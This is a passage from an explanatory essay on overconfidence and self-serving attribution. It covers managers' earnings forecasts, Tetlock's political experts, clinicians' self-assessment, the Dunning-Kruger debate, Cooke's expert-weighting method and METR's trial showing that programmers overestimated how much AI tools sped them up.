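These managers may have credited their skill for what was partly luck, which is the explanation the study was designed to test. But published forecasts do not directly show how a manager explained her success to herself. She might also have become careless, or felt that a good reputation allowed her to take risks.

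### From explanation to forecast

Libby and Rennekamp (2012), in *Self-Serving Attribution Bias, Overconfidence, and the Issuance of Management Forecasts*, came closer to observing each step by which taking credit for success leads to confidence. In an abstract experiment, participants gave internal factors more weight than external ones when explaining good performance. This made them more confident that they would do even better in future, and the added confidence made them more willing to issue a forecast. General optimism and poor calibration, which Libby and Rennekamp treat as lasting traits, also made participants more confident and more willing to forecast.

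The experiment is the most direct evidence that taking credit, confidence in future improvement and willingness to forecast are correlated. But an already high opinion of themselves could lead participants both to credit themselves for a success and to forecast. To rule this out, an experimenter could give randomly chosen participants evidence that a success was due to an easy task, then see whether their forecasts fell.

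Libby and Rennekamp also surveyed experienced financial managers, who thought that other managers were likely to overestimate their own part in a firm's good results, and that overconfidence contributed to the decision to issue earnings forecasts. These are opinions about other people, and Pronin and colleagues found with students that people can readily see a bias in others while missing it in themselves. A manager who thinks her colleagues take too much credit could be right, but her opinion doesn't show how she explains her own results.

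The survey data, which came from the accounting researcher James Hunton, also have a serious problem. After an investigation at Bentley University raised concerns about several of his publications, the *Journal of Accounting Research* published an *Expression of Concern* (2015). In it, the journal reported that Libby and Rennekamp had concluded that nobody could confirm the validity of the survey data, and it advised readers to adjust their inferences accordingly. The survey is therefore best set aside, but the concern doesn't extend to the experiment. Libby and Rennekamp repeated the survey in 2015 with an independent group of financial executives, though the journal's editors did not review that replication.

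#### Explaining bad news to investors

Managers' public explanations are poor evidence of what they believe, because managers have an audience to satisfy. Phonsumlissakul, Audsabumrungrat and Durongwatana (2019), in *The Joint Effect of Accounting Knowledge and Self-serving Attribution*, review research showing that managers rarely blame disappointing earnings on anything inside the firm, and that investors react more strongly to a forecast when it comes with an explanation. They point out that we can't tell from such studies whether the explanations were true or strategic.

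The researchers therefore assigned the explanations themselves. Fifty-eight graduate business students had to decide whether to disclose a forecast of disappointing earnings, and were told whether the cause was internal or external. Overall, the cause did not affect their willingness to disclose. But students who had taken few accounting courses were more likely to withhold the forecast if the cause was internal, while those who had taken many tended to disclose it either way.

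The difference between the less and more knowledgeable students is uncertain because the four groups averaged fewer than 15 students each. The students' situation also differed from that of Libby and Rennekamp's participants, who became willing to forecast because they felt confident after doing well. These students had bad news to report, and those who hid it when it reflected badly on them may not have been overconfident. They may have understood the problem well and wanted to keep it from investors.

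*Heads I Win, Tails It's Chance*, a study by Meng Wang described by The Evidence-Based Investor, reports that self-serving explanations are common among active fund managers and hurt their performance. This is some evidence that managers believe their explanations, since believing them would teach managers the wrong lessons from their trades, while it is hard to see why excuses made only to please clients would harm later results. However, weak managers may simply have more to excuse.

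#### Who publishes a forecast

Research by Paul Hribar and a colleague, summarised by the University of Iowa (2016), found that overconfident chief executives are more likely to issue earnings forecasts voluntarily, and that those forecasts tend to be too optimistic. If confidence affects who makes a forecast, published forecasts give a distorted picture of what managers in general believe.

Suppose that 30 of 100 executives are overconfident, and that 60% of those 30 publish a forecast, compared with 20% of the other 70. An investor who reads only the published forecasts would get 18 of the 32, or 56%, from overconfident executives, who make up only 30% of the group.

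### Political experts after a failed forecast

Philip Tetlock has studied how experts explain their failures. Starting in the 1980s, he asked specialists to put probabilities on political and economic events, waited to see what happened, and then asked them about it. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covers about 28,000 predictions by 284 political scientists, economists and intelligence analysts, according to the You On AI Encyclopedia's entry of the same name.

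In 1988, for example, he asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* reports that, across the questions in this part of his work, experts who were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. That error is large, but it would be stronger evidence if every forecast concerned a different event. The Soviet Union's collapse made many specialists wrong at once, and a group can be unlucky with one event. The 2005 book reduces this problem by covering a much wider range of questions.

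Being wrong did not much reduce the experts' confidence in how they understood politics. Those who should have been most surprised by events remained nearly as confident in their basic judgements as those who had less reason for surprise. They used several defences:

- The forecast was almost right. The attempted coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, could have saved communism.
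- The forecast was wrong only about timing, and the event would still happen.
- Something outside the theory, such as bad luck or an unforeseeable shock, had upset an otherwise sound forecast.
- Politics is too unpredictable for a miss to mean very much.

Experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had been almost right. Experts whose forecasts had come true very rarely said they had been almost wrong, even though a coup had nearly saved communism and so had nearly proved wrong everyone who predicted its fall. The claim that prediction is impossible also conflicts with the experts' earlier confidence, since an expert who believed it should not have been 80% sure of a forecast.

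The claim about timing resembles how students moved the standard for copying prose towards their own score. An expert who predicted that a government would fall by 1993 can drop the date and maintain indefinitely that the forecast could still come true.

In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that in the early 1980s American liberals feared President Reagan was pushing the Soviet leadership towards a new Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change, though the West could contain it. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet nearly everyone felt afterwards that they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, said American pressure had forced the Soviet Union to change.

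#### Motive or habit of thought

In a 1998 paper, Tetlock tested whether some experts are especially prone to these "close-call" arguments. He measured their need for closure, a preference for simple, settled explanations. Those who scored high were particularly likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it threatened their view of the past, and to embrace it when it rescued one of their own failed forecasts. They saw more or less chance in history depending on whether it helped their case.

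The 2005 book makes a related distinction between "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and, according to CXO Advisory, work harder to integrate those that conflict. Foxes forecast more accurately and were less likely to misremember how probable they had thought an event was before it happened. Misremembering this can lead forecasters to believe that a wrong forecast was right, which leaves them with nothing to excuse.

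Tetlock did not vary or measure self-focus, so we don't know whether it contributed to these defences. The Duvals' theory would predict them from self-focused experts who have little chance of improving, as when they have failed to forecast a one-time event like the collapse of the Soviet Union. But the defences could equally come from a need for closure, a wish to protect a professional reputation, or a sincere belief in the theory behind the forecast.

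### When an excuse is good reasoning

A single failed forecast is often weak evidence against a theory, so it would be a mistake for an expert to abandon her whole view of politics after each one. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) used a formal model that covers both Bayesian and biased learning to show when apparent resistance to unwelcome information may be consistent with Bayes' rule. They also note that later research tended to cast doubt on the older view that people resist such information.

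Tetlock answered this objection by using the experts' own estimates. Before the event, he asked them how confident they were in their view, how likely a given outcome would be if that view was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. He could then calculate how much each expert's confidence should change once the outcome was known.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her theory of the Soviet Union. Her theory gives the country a 20% chance of collapsing and a rival theory gives it a 60% chance. After the collapse, she should be

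(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%

sure of her theory. She should still think it is more likely than not to be right, so keeping her view is not by itself a sign of bias. But she should have moved 23 percentage points. In Tetlock's data, as *Expert Political judgment* reports, foxes moved about 59% as far as they should have and hedgehogs about 19%. In this example, a fox would end up about 67% sure and a hedgehog about 76% sure. In some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction, becoming more confident after a result that their own earlier numbers counted against them.

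A good excuse can change the calculation, because an expert may learn how a collapse happened as well as the fact that it did. Suppose that under her theory there was a 15% chance that a coup by hardliners would fail and a collapse would follow, and under the rival theory a 20% chance. If that happens, her confidence in her theory should fall by only 5 points, to 75%, so the "almost right" defence is sound in this case.

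Her opponent should use the same reasoning. Someone who was 80% sure of the rival theory should become 92% sure after learning only that the country collapsed, but 84% sure after learning that it collapsed following a failed coup. Tetlock's successful forecasters very rarely conceded that a near miss weakened their case, so at least some of the experts were probably applying the argument selectively. This asymmetry doesn't show which ones, and experts whose forecasts failed have more reason than successful ones to think about how events might have gone differently.

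The other defences can also be sound. If an expert predicts that a regime will fall provided sanctions continue, and the sanctions end, her forecast has not been tested. An outside shock is a fair excuse if the forecast explicitly assumed there would be none. A forecast that was wrong about timing may deserve some credit if the event comes a month late, but not if it never comes. In each case it matters whether the expert stated the condition beforehand, because if she adds it after the forecast fails, she may sincerely think she always meant it, and nobody can check.

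A series of excuses is easier to judge than a single one. An expert whose 80% forecasts are sound should expect to be wrong one time in five, sometimes through bad luck. If she made 20 such forecasts about unrelated events and only nine came true, each of the 11 misses might have a good excuse, but a well-calibrated forecaster would get so few right less than once in a thousand such series. Even if every excuse is true, surprises are evidently more common than she allowed for, and she should lower her confidence.

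### Whether feedback and scoring help

Finance professionals get plenty of regular feedback from markets on their forecasts, but they remain overconfident. *Learning to be overprecise* (2024) examined more than 40,000 forecast ranges that financial professionals gave in a German survey over 20 years. About 200 people from banks, insurers and other companies took part each month, according to Merkle (2023). Their ranges were too narrow throughout, and the group showed no sign of learning.

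The forecasters narrowed their ranges after a hit and widened them after a miss, as a Bayesian learner would, but not by enough to become well calibrated. To see how someone can keep adjusting without improving, suppose a forecaster wants her ranges to contain the truth 90% of the time. Ranges of the right width will produce nine hits for every miss, so to keep them at that width she must widen them after a miss by nine times as much as she narrows them after a hit. If she widens them by only three times as much, they will shrink until she is right about 75% of the time, and then stay there. Treating some of her misses as bad luck would be enough to cause this. The study found that other predictions of the Bayesian model failed and that self-serving attribution fitted the data better, though it inferred the attributions from the ranges and did not ask the forecasters for their explanations.

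A study of American finance chiefs had a similar result. Benefits Canada reports that over 12 years, researchers collected 14,800 of these executives' forecasts of one-year stock market returns. The forecasts were accurate on average, so the executives were not too optimistic, but they greatly underestimated how much returns vary, even after their earlier forecasts had proved wrong.

Market results make it unusually easy to excuse a bad forecast. A finance chief may never look up what she predicted a year ago, and can always find an event to explain why the result was different. Forecasting tournaments make this somewhat harder by asking questions with a clear deadline and scoring the answers. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score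 is 0. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.64, even if it nearly happened. If events to which she gives 80% happen only 45% of the time, her average score is 0.37. She would have averaged 0.25 by saying 45% each time.

In a talk published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said the first forecasting tournaments had shown that selecting the right people, training them, putting them in teams and combining their forecasts well can make forecasts of messy real-world events more accurate. Don Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2017 on a three-year tournament in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of events. The forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, exceeding it by only about 3 percentage points, and training reduced their overconfidence further.

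This is a remarkable contrast with Tetlock's earlier experts, but scoring may not be the main reason for it. The forecasters had volunteered to have their accuracy measured, and they answered shorter-term questions, which are often easier. They could also update their forecasts as news came in. The organisers assigned training at random, so its benefit is well established, but they scored everybody, so there was no comparable unscored group for measuring the effect of scoring. Huffman and colleagues' managers knew their rank every quarter and had money at stake, and their example suggests that a clear score may not be enough if people can still misremember it.

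## Scientists and doctors rating their own competence

Few experts enter forecasting tournaments or learn their rank every quarter. Someone who needs a surgeon or an adviser on animal disease usually has no score to go by and has to rely on the expert's reputation, credentials or self-assessment.

### Which scientists will be right?

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether scientists can tell which of them will give accurate answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Each group had 13 to 25 members, from relative beginners to people with decades of experience.

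Participants first told their group about their training and experience, in some workshops for only about a minute. Each person then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions about the group's subject. Each workshop had five to ten questions, and the researchers knew the answers, some from experiments not yet published. For each question, participants gave a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contained the true value. After seeing and usually discussing one another's answers, they answered again in private.

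Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. In the six groups, the correlation between people's self-ratings and their average peer rating ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. People with more years of experience also got higher ratings from their peers, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues compared peers' ratings with how accurate each person's best guesses were, before and after discussion. None of the 12 correlations was statistically significant, and in three of them, people with higher ratings tended to be less accurate.

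That is weaker evidence against reputation than it sounds, because in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Better-regarded experts tended to be slightly more accurate: the average correlation across the six groups, weighted by group size, is about 0.19 before discussion and almost the same afterwards. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.37. If ratings and accuracy follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.19 means that the higher-rated of two experts will be more accurate about 56% of the time. A longer test might have shown a somewhat stronger relationship, since luck has a large effect on scores with only five or ten questions.

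Burgman and colleagues did not report how well *self*-ratings predicted accuracy. Self-ratings could have done better than the peers' ratings, even though the two had an overall correlation of 0.85. In principle, self-ratings could have correlated with accuracy at up to about 0.68, but the experts would have to have known a lot about their own accuracy that their peers didn't, which seems unlikely but isn't impossible.

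The workshops also tested credentials only indirectly, through the peers' ratings. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested them more directly, by asking 76 people questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Professors and people with doctorates were not clearly more accurate or better calibrated than the rest, and neither age nor type of employer made a clear difference. There was some evidence that the 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't.

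Most of Burgman's participants rated themselves slightly lower than their peers rated them, although those with higher status were less modest. A more likely explanation than self-flattery is that participants judged themselves and each other by the same clues, such as years of experience, and gave those clues too much weight.

### Doctors compared with outside measures

Doctors have a practical reason to judge their own skills, because they often choose which courses to take to keep those skills up to date. In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) looked for studies that checked doctors' self-ratings against an outside measure, such as an exam, an observed procedure or a review of patients' charts. Of 725 articles, 17 qualified, and these contained 20 comparisons. Thirteen showed little or no relationship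 between self-ratings and the outside measure, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive relationship.

The 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in one of the 13 injected a simulated knee, and the more confident ones tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.25). In one of the seven, doctors who thought they were good with patients from other cultures had more satisfied patients. Another of the seven, a study of 55 Canadian primary care doctors, is doubtful. Davis and colleagues count it as positive, but they also report that the doctors who considered themselves most sensitive to patients' emotions were less accurate at recognising depression and anxiety.

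Several of the studies found that the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones judged themselves worst.

The count of 13 to 7 probably makes doctors look worse at self-assessment than they are. Many of the studies were small, and a small study that misses a weak relationship is counted the same way as one where no relationship exists. For example, 67 general practitioners in New Zealand rated their knowledge and then took true-false tests. The correlations were around 0.2 and not significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study of that size will detect it only about 37% of the time.

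Larger collections of evidence do suggest a weak positive relationship between self-ratings and performance. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* combined 22 meta-analyses on abilities that included medical skills, intelligence and sport, and found an average correlation of 0.29. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* found a correlation of 0.32. With a correlation of 0.29, someone who always trusts the more self-assured of two people will pick the better one about 59% of the time. That percentage may be lower among practising doctors, because they have all passed similar exams and differ less in ability than the general population does.

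Some of the disagreement between doctors' self-ratings and outside measures also comes from flaws in the measures. In *An assessment of the simulated performance of basic clinical procedures*, junior doctors performed the kinds of procedures a hospital would expect of a new graduate, and did so again seven months later. Their self-ratings had almost no relationship with the share of steps they got right, with correlations of 0.08 and −0.11. But the second time, their self-ratings correlated more strongly with an observer's overall rating (0.42) than the observers' ratings did with the share of correct steps (0.22). How well these doctors seem to have judged their own skill therefore depends on which outside measure is used.

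### What surgeons can and can't notice

*Self-Assessment of Surgical Skills* (2020) reviewed 40 studies with 1,753 participants. When people misjudged their surgical skills, they tended to overestimate them. Older and more experienced people were more accurate, and stress made people less accurate.

*Accuracy of self-assessment in gastrointestinal endoscopy* (Scaffidi, Li and colleagues, 2023) also found that experience helps doctors rate themselves accurately. It could pool only three studies, from which it estimated that about 95% of the differences between doctors' self-ratings and outside ratings would fall between −45 and 35 percentage points for novices, −55 and 47 for intermediates, and −14 and 21 for experts.

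Scaffidi and colleagues conclude that experts assess themselves accurately. That may be right, but the experts' self-ratings could also be close to their scores because they were all good. Suppose that every expert deserves a score between 85 and 95 and rates herself at random within that range. No self-rating will be off by more than 10 points, but a patient couldn't use the ratings to tell which of two experts is better.

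A study of ear surgeons did find this lack of insight among specialists. In *Quantifying Soft‐Surgery in Cochlear Implantation* (Aebischer, Mantokoudis and colleagues, 2026), 30 internationally recognised surgeons with a median of 20 years' experience inserted hearing implants into artificial models of the inner ear. Sensors measured the force, pressure and movement that could damage a patient's remaining hearing, and the researchers combined six such measures into one score. After each of two insertions, the surgeons rated from 1 to 10 how gentle they had been.

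The self-ratings had no detectable relationship with the measured scores (a rank correlation of −0.08). The surgeons also couldn't tell which of their own two insertions had gone better, even when they rated the two at least three points apart. The second result is more useful because surgeons from different countries used the rating scale differently, which could hide a real relationship in comparisons between surgeons but not between two ratings by the same surgeon.

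Aebischer and colleagues think the surgeons failed because the important events were too small to feel. Some of the forces were below what human fingers can detect, and the electrode moved by thousandths of a millimetre. If so, the surgeons lacked the information they needed, and neither honesty nor careful reflection would have helped.

Other doctors lack feedback for different reasons. In *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) point out that a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis may never find out, because the patient recovers anyway, goes to another clinic or dies.

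Fraundorf and colleagues also argue that researchers should distinguish calibration from *resolution*, the extent to which a doctor is more confident in the diagnoses that turn out to be right. People's resolution seems reasonably good. When allowed to skip questions, they tend to skip the ones they would have got wrong. A doctor might therefore be a poor judge of how she compares with her colleagues but still know when to look something up or refer a patient, which probably matters more to the patient. Studies that collect only one overall rating can't measure resolution.

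#### Showing doctors their own performance

If doctors misjudge themselves because they lack information, giving them that information should help. *Educational interventions that improve the accuracy of self-assessment in health professions* (Wiseman, Spencer and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of this approach. Written scoring criteria made self-ratings more accurate in 11 of 14 studies, and watching video did so in 5 of 12.

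In *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians*, Pattni, Scaffidi and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine studies with 240 participants, nearly all of them trainees. Watching a recording of oneself made self-assessments more accurate in only two of eight studies, while watching someone else's performance for comparison helped in three of four.

These are the closest medical studies to the experiments on self-focus, some of which showed participants live video of themselves. Doctors watching themselves operate were presumably thinking about themselves, and on the whole it didn't help them much. Seeing what good work looks like helped more often. But nobody measured self-focus in these studies, the numbers are tiny, and a recording gives doctors information about their performance that a mirror wouldn't. The results are therefore at best a hint that attention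 to oneself is less useful than a clear standard.

Yates, Gough and Brazil (2022) argue in *Self-assessment* that more accurate self-ratings don't make doctors any better at their work, and complain that researchers still rely on self-ratings. They found 63 studies in which the only evidence that a course had taught people anything was the participants' own reports.

### Poor self-knowledge without self-flattery

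A weak correlation between self-ratings and performance shows that people don't know how good they are compared with others, but it doesn't by itself show that they are trying to think well of themselves. If doctors rated themselves by rolling dice, the correlation would be zero, and about half of the below-average doctors would rate themselves below average.

Inaccurate self-ratings suggest self-flattery only if they tend to be too high, and in medicine the direction of the errors varies. The surgical review found mostly overestimation. But doctors' initial self-ratings were inaccurate in five of Pattni and colleagues' nine studies, and two of those five found underestimation, one found overestimation and two found a mixture. In Scaffidi and colleagues' analysis, the ranges of error for novices, intermediates and experts were all centred within about 5 points of zero, so novices' errors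 were often large but did not lean in one direction on average.

Even consistent overestimation wouldn't establish a motive. A trainee who has never seen an expert operate may overrate her work because she doesn't know how much better it could be. These studies didn't ask doctors to explain their results, so they couldn't detect a self-serving bias. An experimenter could test for one by showing the ear surgeons their measured scores and asking what caused them. If the artificial ears were identical, and surgeons credited their technique for a good insertion but blamed the ear for a bad one, that would be evidence of the bias.

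### Do the least skilled overrate themselves most?

The finding that the weakest doctors judge themselves least accurately resembles a famous claim in psychology. In *Unskilled and unaware of it*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested people on humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but thought they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill make mistakes and also fail to notice them, because recognising an ungrammatical sentence, for example, takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one.

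Critics reply that the same graph would appear even if unskilled people judged themselves no worse than anyone else. They have two main reasons.

One objection is regression to the mean. Suppose a student usually gets 12 questions out of 20 right and estimates her score at 12. If she gets 9 on an unlucky day, her bad luck puts her among the low scorers and also makes her estimate 3 points too high. If she gets 15 on a lucky day, she joins the high scorers and the same estimate is 3 points too low, though her opinion of herself hasn't changed. The Psychologist describes this objection as a complaint that researchers "double-dip", using one test both to sort people by skill and to check their self-estimates.

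The other reason is that people are unsure how they compare with others, and most guess that they are somewhat above average. Fortune (2023) describes a study in which the lowest-scoring students thought they had beaten 62% of the others and the highest-scoring students thought they had beaten 68%. If nearly everyone guesses about 65%, the lowest scorers will be the most wrong.

PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) describes a simulation in which researchers gave 1,154 imaginary people random test scores and self-ratings. The bottom quarter scored at the 12.5th percentile on average but rated themselves at about the 50th, 37.5 points too high. The lowest-scoring students in Fortune's example overestimated themselves by 49.5 points. Random guessing would therefore account for about three-quarters of the students' error, and a general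 tendency to rate oneself 12 points above the middle would account for the rest.

People who guess at random in the simulation have no self-knowledge, and those in the bottom quarter really do overestimate themselves. The simulation shows only that we can't tell from the graph whether they have less insight than the people at the top, who guess just as randomly.

#### Tests that could separate the explanations

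If Kruger and Dunning are right, less skilled people's self-estimates should be less closely related to their real ability, and more widely scattered, than skilled people's. On the critics' view, self-estimates should rise steadily with ability and be equally scattered at every skill level.

Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested this in 2020 by comparing people's estimates of their own intelligence with their scores on an intelligence test. The errors were about the same size at every level of ability, as the critics would predict. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects that this probably resulted from how they converted people's answers into IQ points. They spaced the points evenly, but IQ scores follow a bell curve, so a step near either end is worth more points than a step in the middle.

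Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, repeated the analysis with a nationally representative group of British children. They combined 18 ability tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, which should greatly reduce the role of luck, and did find the effect. However, the children had rated their cleverness and school performance, not their test results, so some may have defined cleverness differently from the researchers.

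*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) looked more directly at whether unskilled people lack insight. In the experiment, 151 students and graduates attempted 48 visual puzzles that measured their skill. They then attempted another 90 and rated their confidence after each answer. Using separate puzzles to measure skill and confidence avoids the double-dipping problem.

Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.57 when people estimated their rank and −0.43 when they estimated their score, so regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation.

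The confidence ratings fit Kruger and Dunning's account less well. Weaker participants were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as the account predicts. But this is almost unavoidable, because someone who is guessing can't know which guesses are right. McIntosh and colleagues therefore worked out how well each person could have told right answers from wrong ones given what they knew, and compared this with how well they actually told them apart. On this measure, weaker participants did as well as stronger ones, and they were also less confident on average.

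McIntosh and colleagues then estimated how much of the overestimation came from poor scores and how much from poor insight, and found that nearly all of it came from poor scores. That is partly arithmetic, because for any given self-estimate, a lower score means more overestimation. But differences in insight did not add to the pattern, and if anything slightly reduced it, which is hard to reconcile with the original explanation.

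*Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) reports a similar result outside the laboratory: people who know little about politics generally admit it.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that low scorers tend to overrate themselves, but gives only mixed support to the claim that their lack of skill stops them from noticing. Davis and colleagues' review includes a study of 311 trainee family doctors in which those in the lowest quarter on an exam predicted their scores poorly. A hospital should distrust these trainees' self-ratings whatever the cause, but the cause affects how to correct them. If Kruger and Dunning are right, the trainees need to become more skilled before they can see their faults. If the critics are right, showing them their scores may be enough.

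### Testing experts instead of asking them

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to decide which experts to trust without requiring them to rate themselves. He described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, and Burgman and colleagues based their workshops partly on his procedures.

Cooke's method starts with seed questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

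The calibration score measures how well the results fit this. For *N* seed questions, one calculates

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *s* is the share of true values that fell into an interval, *p* is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, which one can look up in a standard table (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

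An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. It is

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

where *r* is the share of all the plausible values that an interval covers. The score is higher if the expert concentrates her probability in a small part of the scale, and one averages it over the questions. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information.

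In this invented example, two experts answer 20 seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, each expert's ranges all have the same width.

| | Anna | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 5%, 50% and 95% values | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in each of the four intervals | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.12 |
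| Share of the weight | 65% | 35% |

Bill's ranges are a third as wide as Anna's, which makes him five times as informative. But they contain the true value only 70% of the time instead of 90%, so he is overprecise, and Anna gets most of the weight when their forecasts are combined. If she says there is a 30% chance that a disease will spread and he says 5%, the weighted forecast is 21%, compared with 17.5% if they counted equally.

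The method penalizes more severe overprecision heavily. If the true values had fallen evenly across Bill's four intervals, so that his ranges contained only half of them, his calibration score would be about 0.0001 and his share of the weight less than a tenth of 1%. Unlike the political experts who said they had been almost right, he would get no credit for near misses.

#### Do the weights beat a simple average?

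Cooke and his colleagues found that forecasts weighted in this way usually scored better than forecasts that counted every expert equally. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that they had used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, which gives the weighted forecasts an unfair advantage. For 14 studies, he left out one question at a time, set the weights with the others, and tested them on the one left out. The weighted forecasts scored better in only nine of the 14 studies, and a coin tossed 14 times would land heads at least nine times about 21% of the time.

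Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair in the other direction. If Bill did badly on a question, leaving it out raises his weight in the forecast for that same question. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two approaches in 33 newer studies, holding back larger groups of questions. The weighted forecasts did better in 26 of them, which is very unlikely to be luck. This is fairly good evidence that the weights help, though Cooke has an interest in the result.

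The calibration score is also very noisy. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so even such an expert is about as likely to score 0.1 as 0.9. The weights of two perfectly calibrated and equally informative experts would differ by a factor of nine or more in about one case in nine. Anna's advantage over Bill is of that size, so 20 questions are not really enough to be sure that she is better calibrated.

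The seed questions also have to resemble the questions that matter. An expert may know the results of past outbreaks well but have no special insight into a new disease. Burgman and colleagues favour testing experts, but ask who should set the tests and how many questions are enough. They expected experts to resist, yet only one of their 124 participants refused to let them use the answers.

When testing isn't possible, averaging the answers of several experts is a reasonable substitute. In Burgman's workshops, accuracy improved after people saw and discussed one another's answers. In five of the six workshops, the group's average after discussion was at least about as accurate as its best-regarded member.

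## Programmers estimating how much AI speeds them up

To estimate how much time an AI tool saved her, a programmer has to compare the hours she worked with the hours she would have worked without it. She never observes the hours without the tool, whereas a surgeon rating her last operation is judging something that happened.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how well programmers estimate how much AI speeds them up. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

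### A trial with the tools of early 2025

Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then randomly allowed AI for 136 of the tasks and forbade it for the other 110. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

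The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table shows all these figures for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
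| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the slowdown may have been very small. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* puts the probability that AI slowed such programmers down on average at only 66% to 79%, assuming repeated trials would vary as much as trials in medicine and economics do.

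The evidence that these programmers overestimated the benefit is much stronger. Even if AI added only 2% to their time, their average estimate would still be off by 22 percentage points. That estimate is about five standard errors from the measured result.

The slowdown found in the trial is now out of date because AI tools have improved so much since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research and development, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. The trial still shows how wrong experienced people can be about their own working time.

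### Why doing the work did not correct the forecast

The programmers knew roughly how long each task had taken. They reported their own times, and on the tasks the researchers could check, those times showed a slowdown of 24%, compared with 25% from screen recordings. The programmers therefore had evidence of how AI affected their speed, but it was hard for any one of them to interpret.

Each programmer completed about 15 tasks of very different lengths. The forecasts of time without AI averaged a little under two hours, with a standard deviation of 60 to 80 minutes. If one programmer's tasks varied that much, the difference between her average times with and without AI would have a standard error of about 35 minutes, which is too large to reliably detect a slowdown of 20 minutes.

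Someone with such poor evidence will mostly keep the belief she started with. If the programmers' impressions were right on average, their final estimate matches what Moore and Healy's formula gives with 91% of the weight on their forecast and 9% on the result.

The programmers were wrong about AI's average effect on their speed, but they had some insight into which tasks suited it. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take with AI correlated at 0.64 with the actual times. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of their time, it did not slow them down, and the less they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down.

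Programmers do not always overestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which programmers completed a small, self-contained task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but estimated the gain at about 35%. The confidence interval for the true gain was 21% to 89%, so this apparent underestimate could be due to chance. Still, the programmers' estimates in the two trials were only 15 points apart, although the measured effects were very different. Programmers who vaguely believed that AI saves a quarter or a third of their time would overestimate the gain in one trial and underestimate it in the other.

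### Was the error self-serving?

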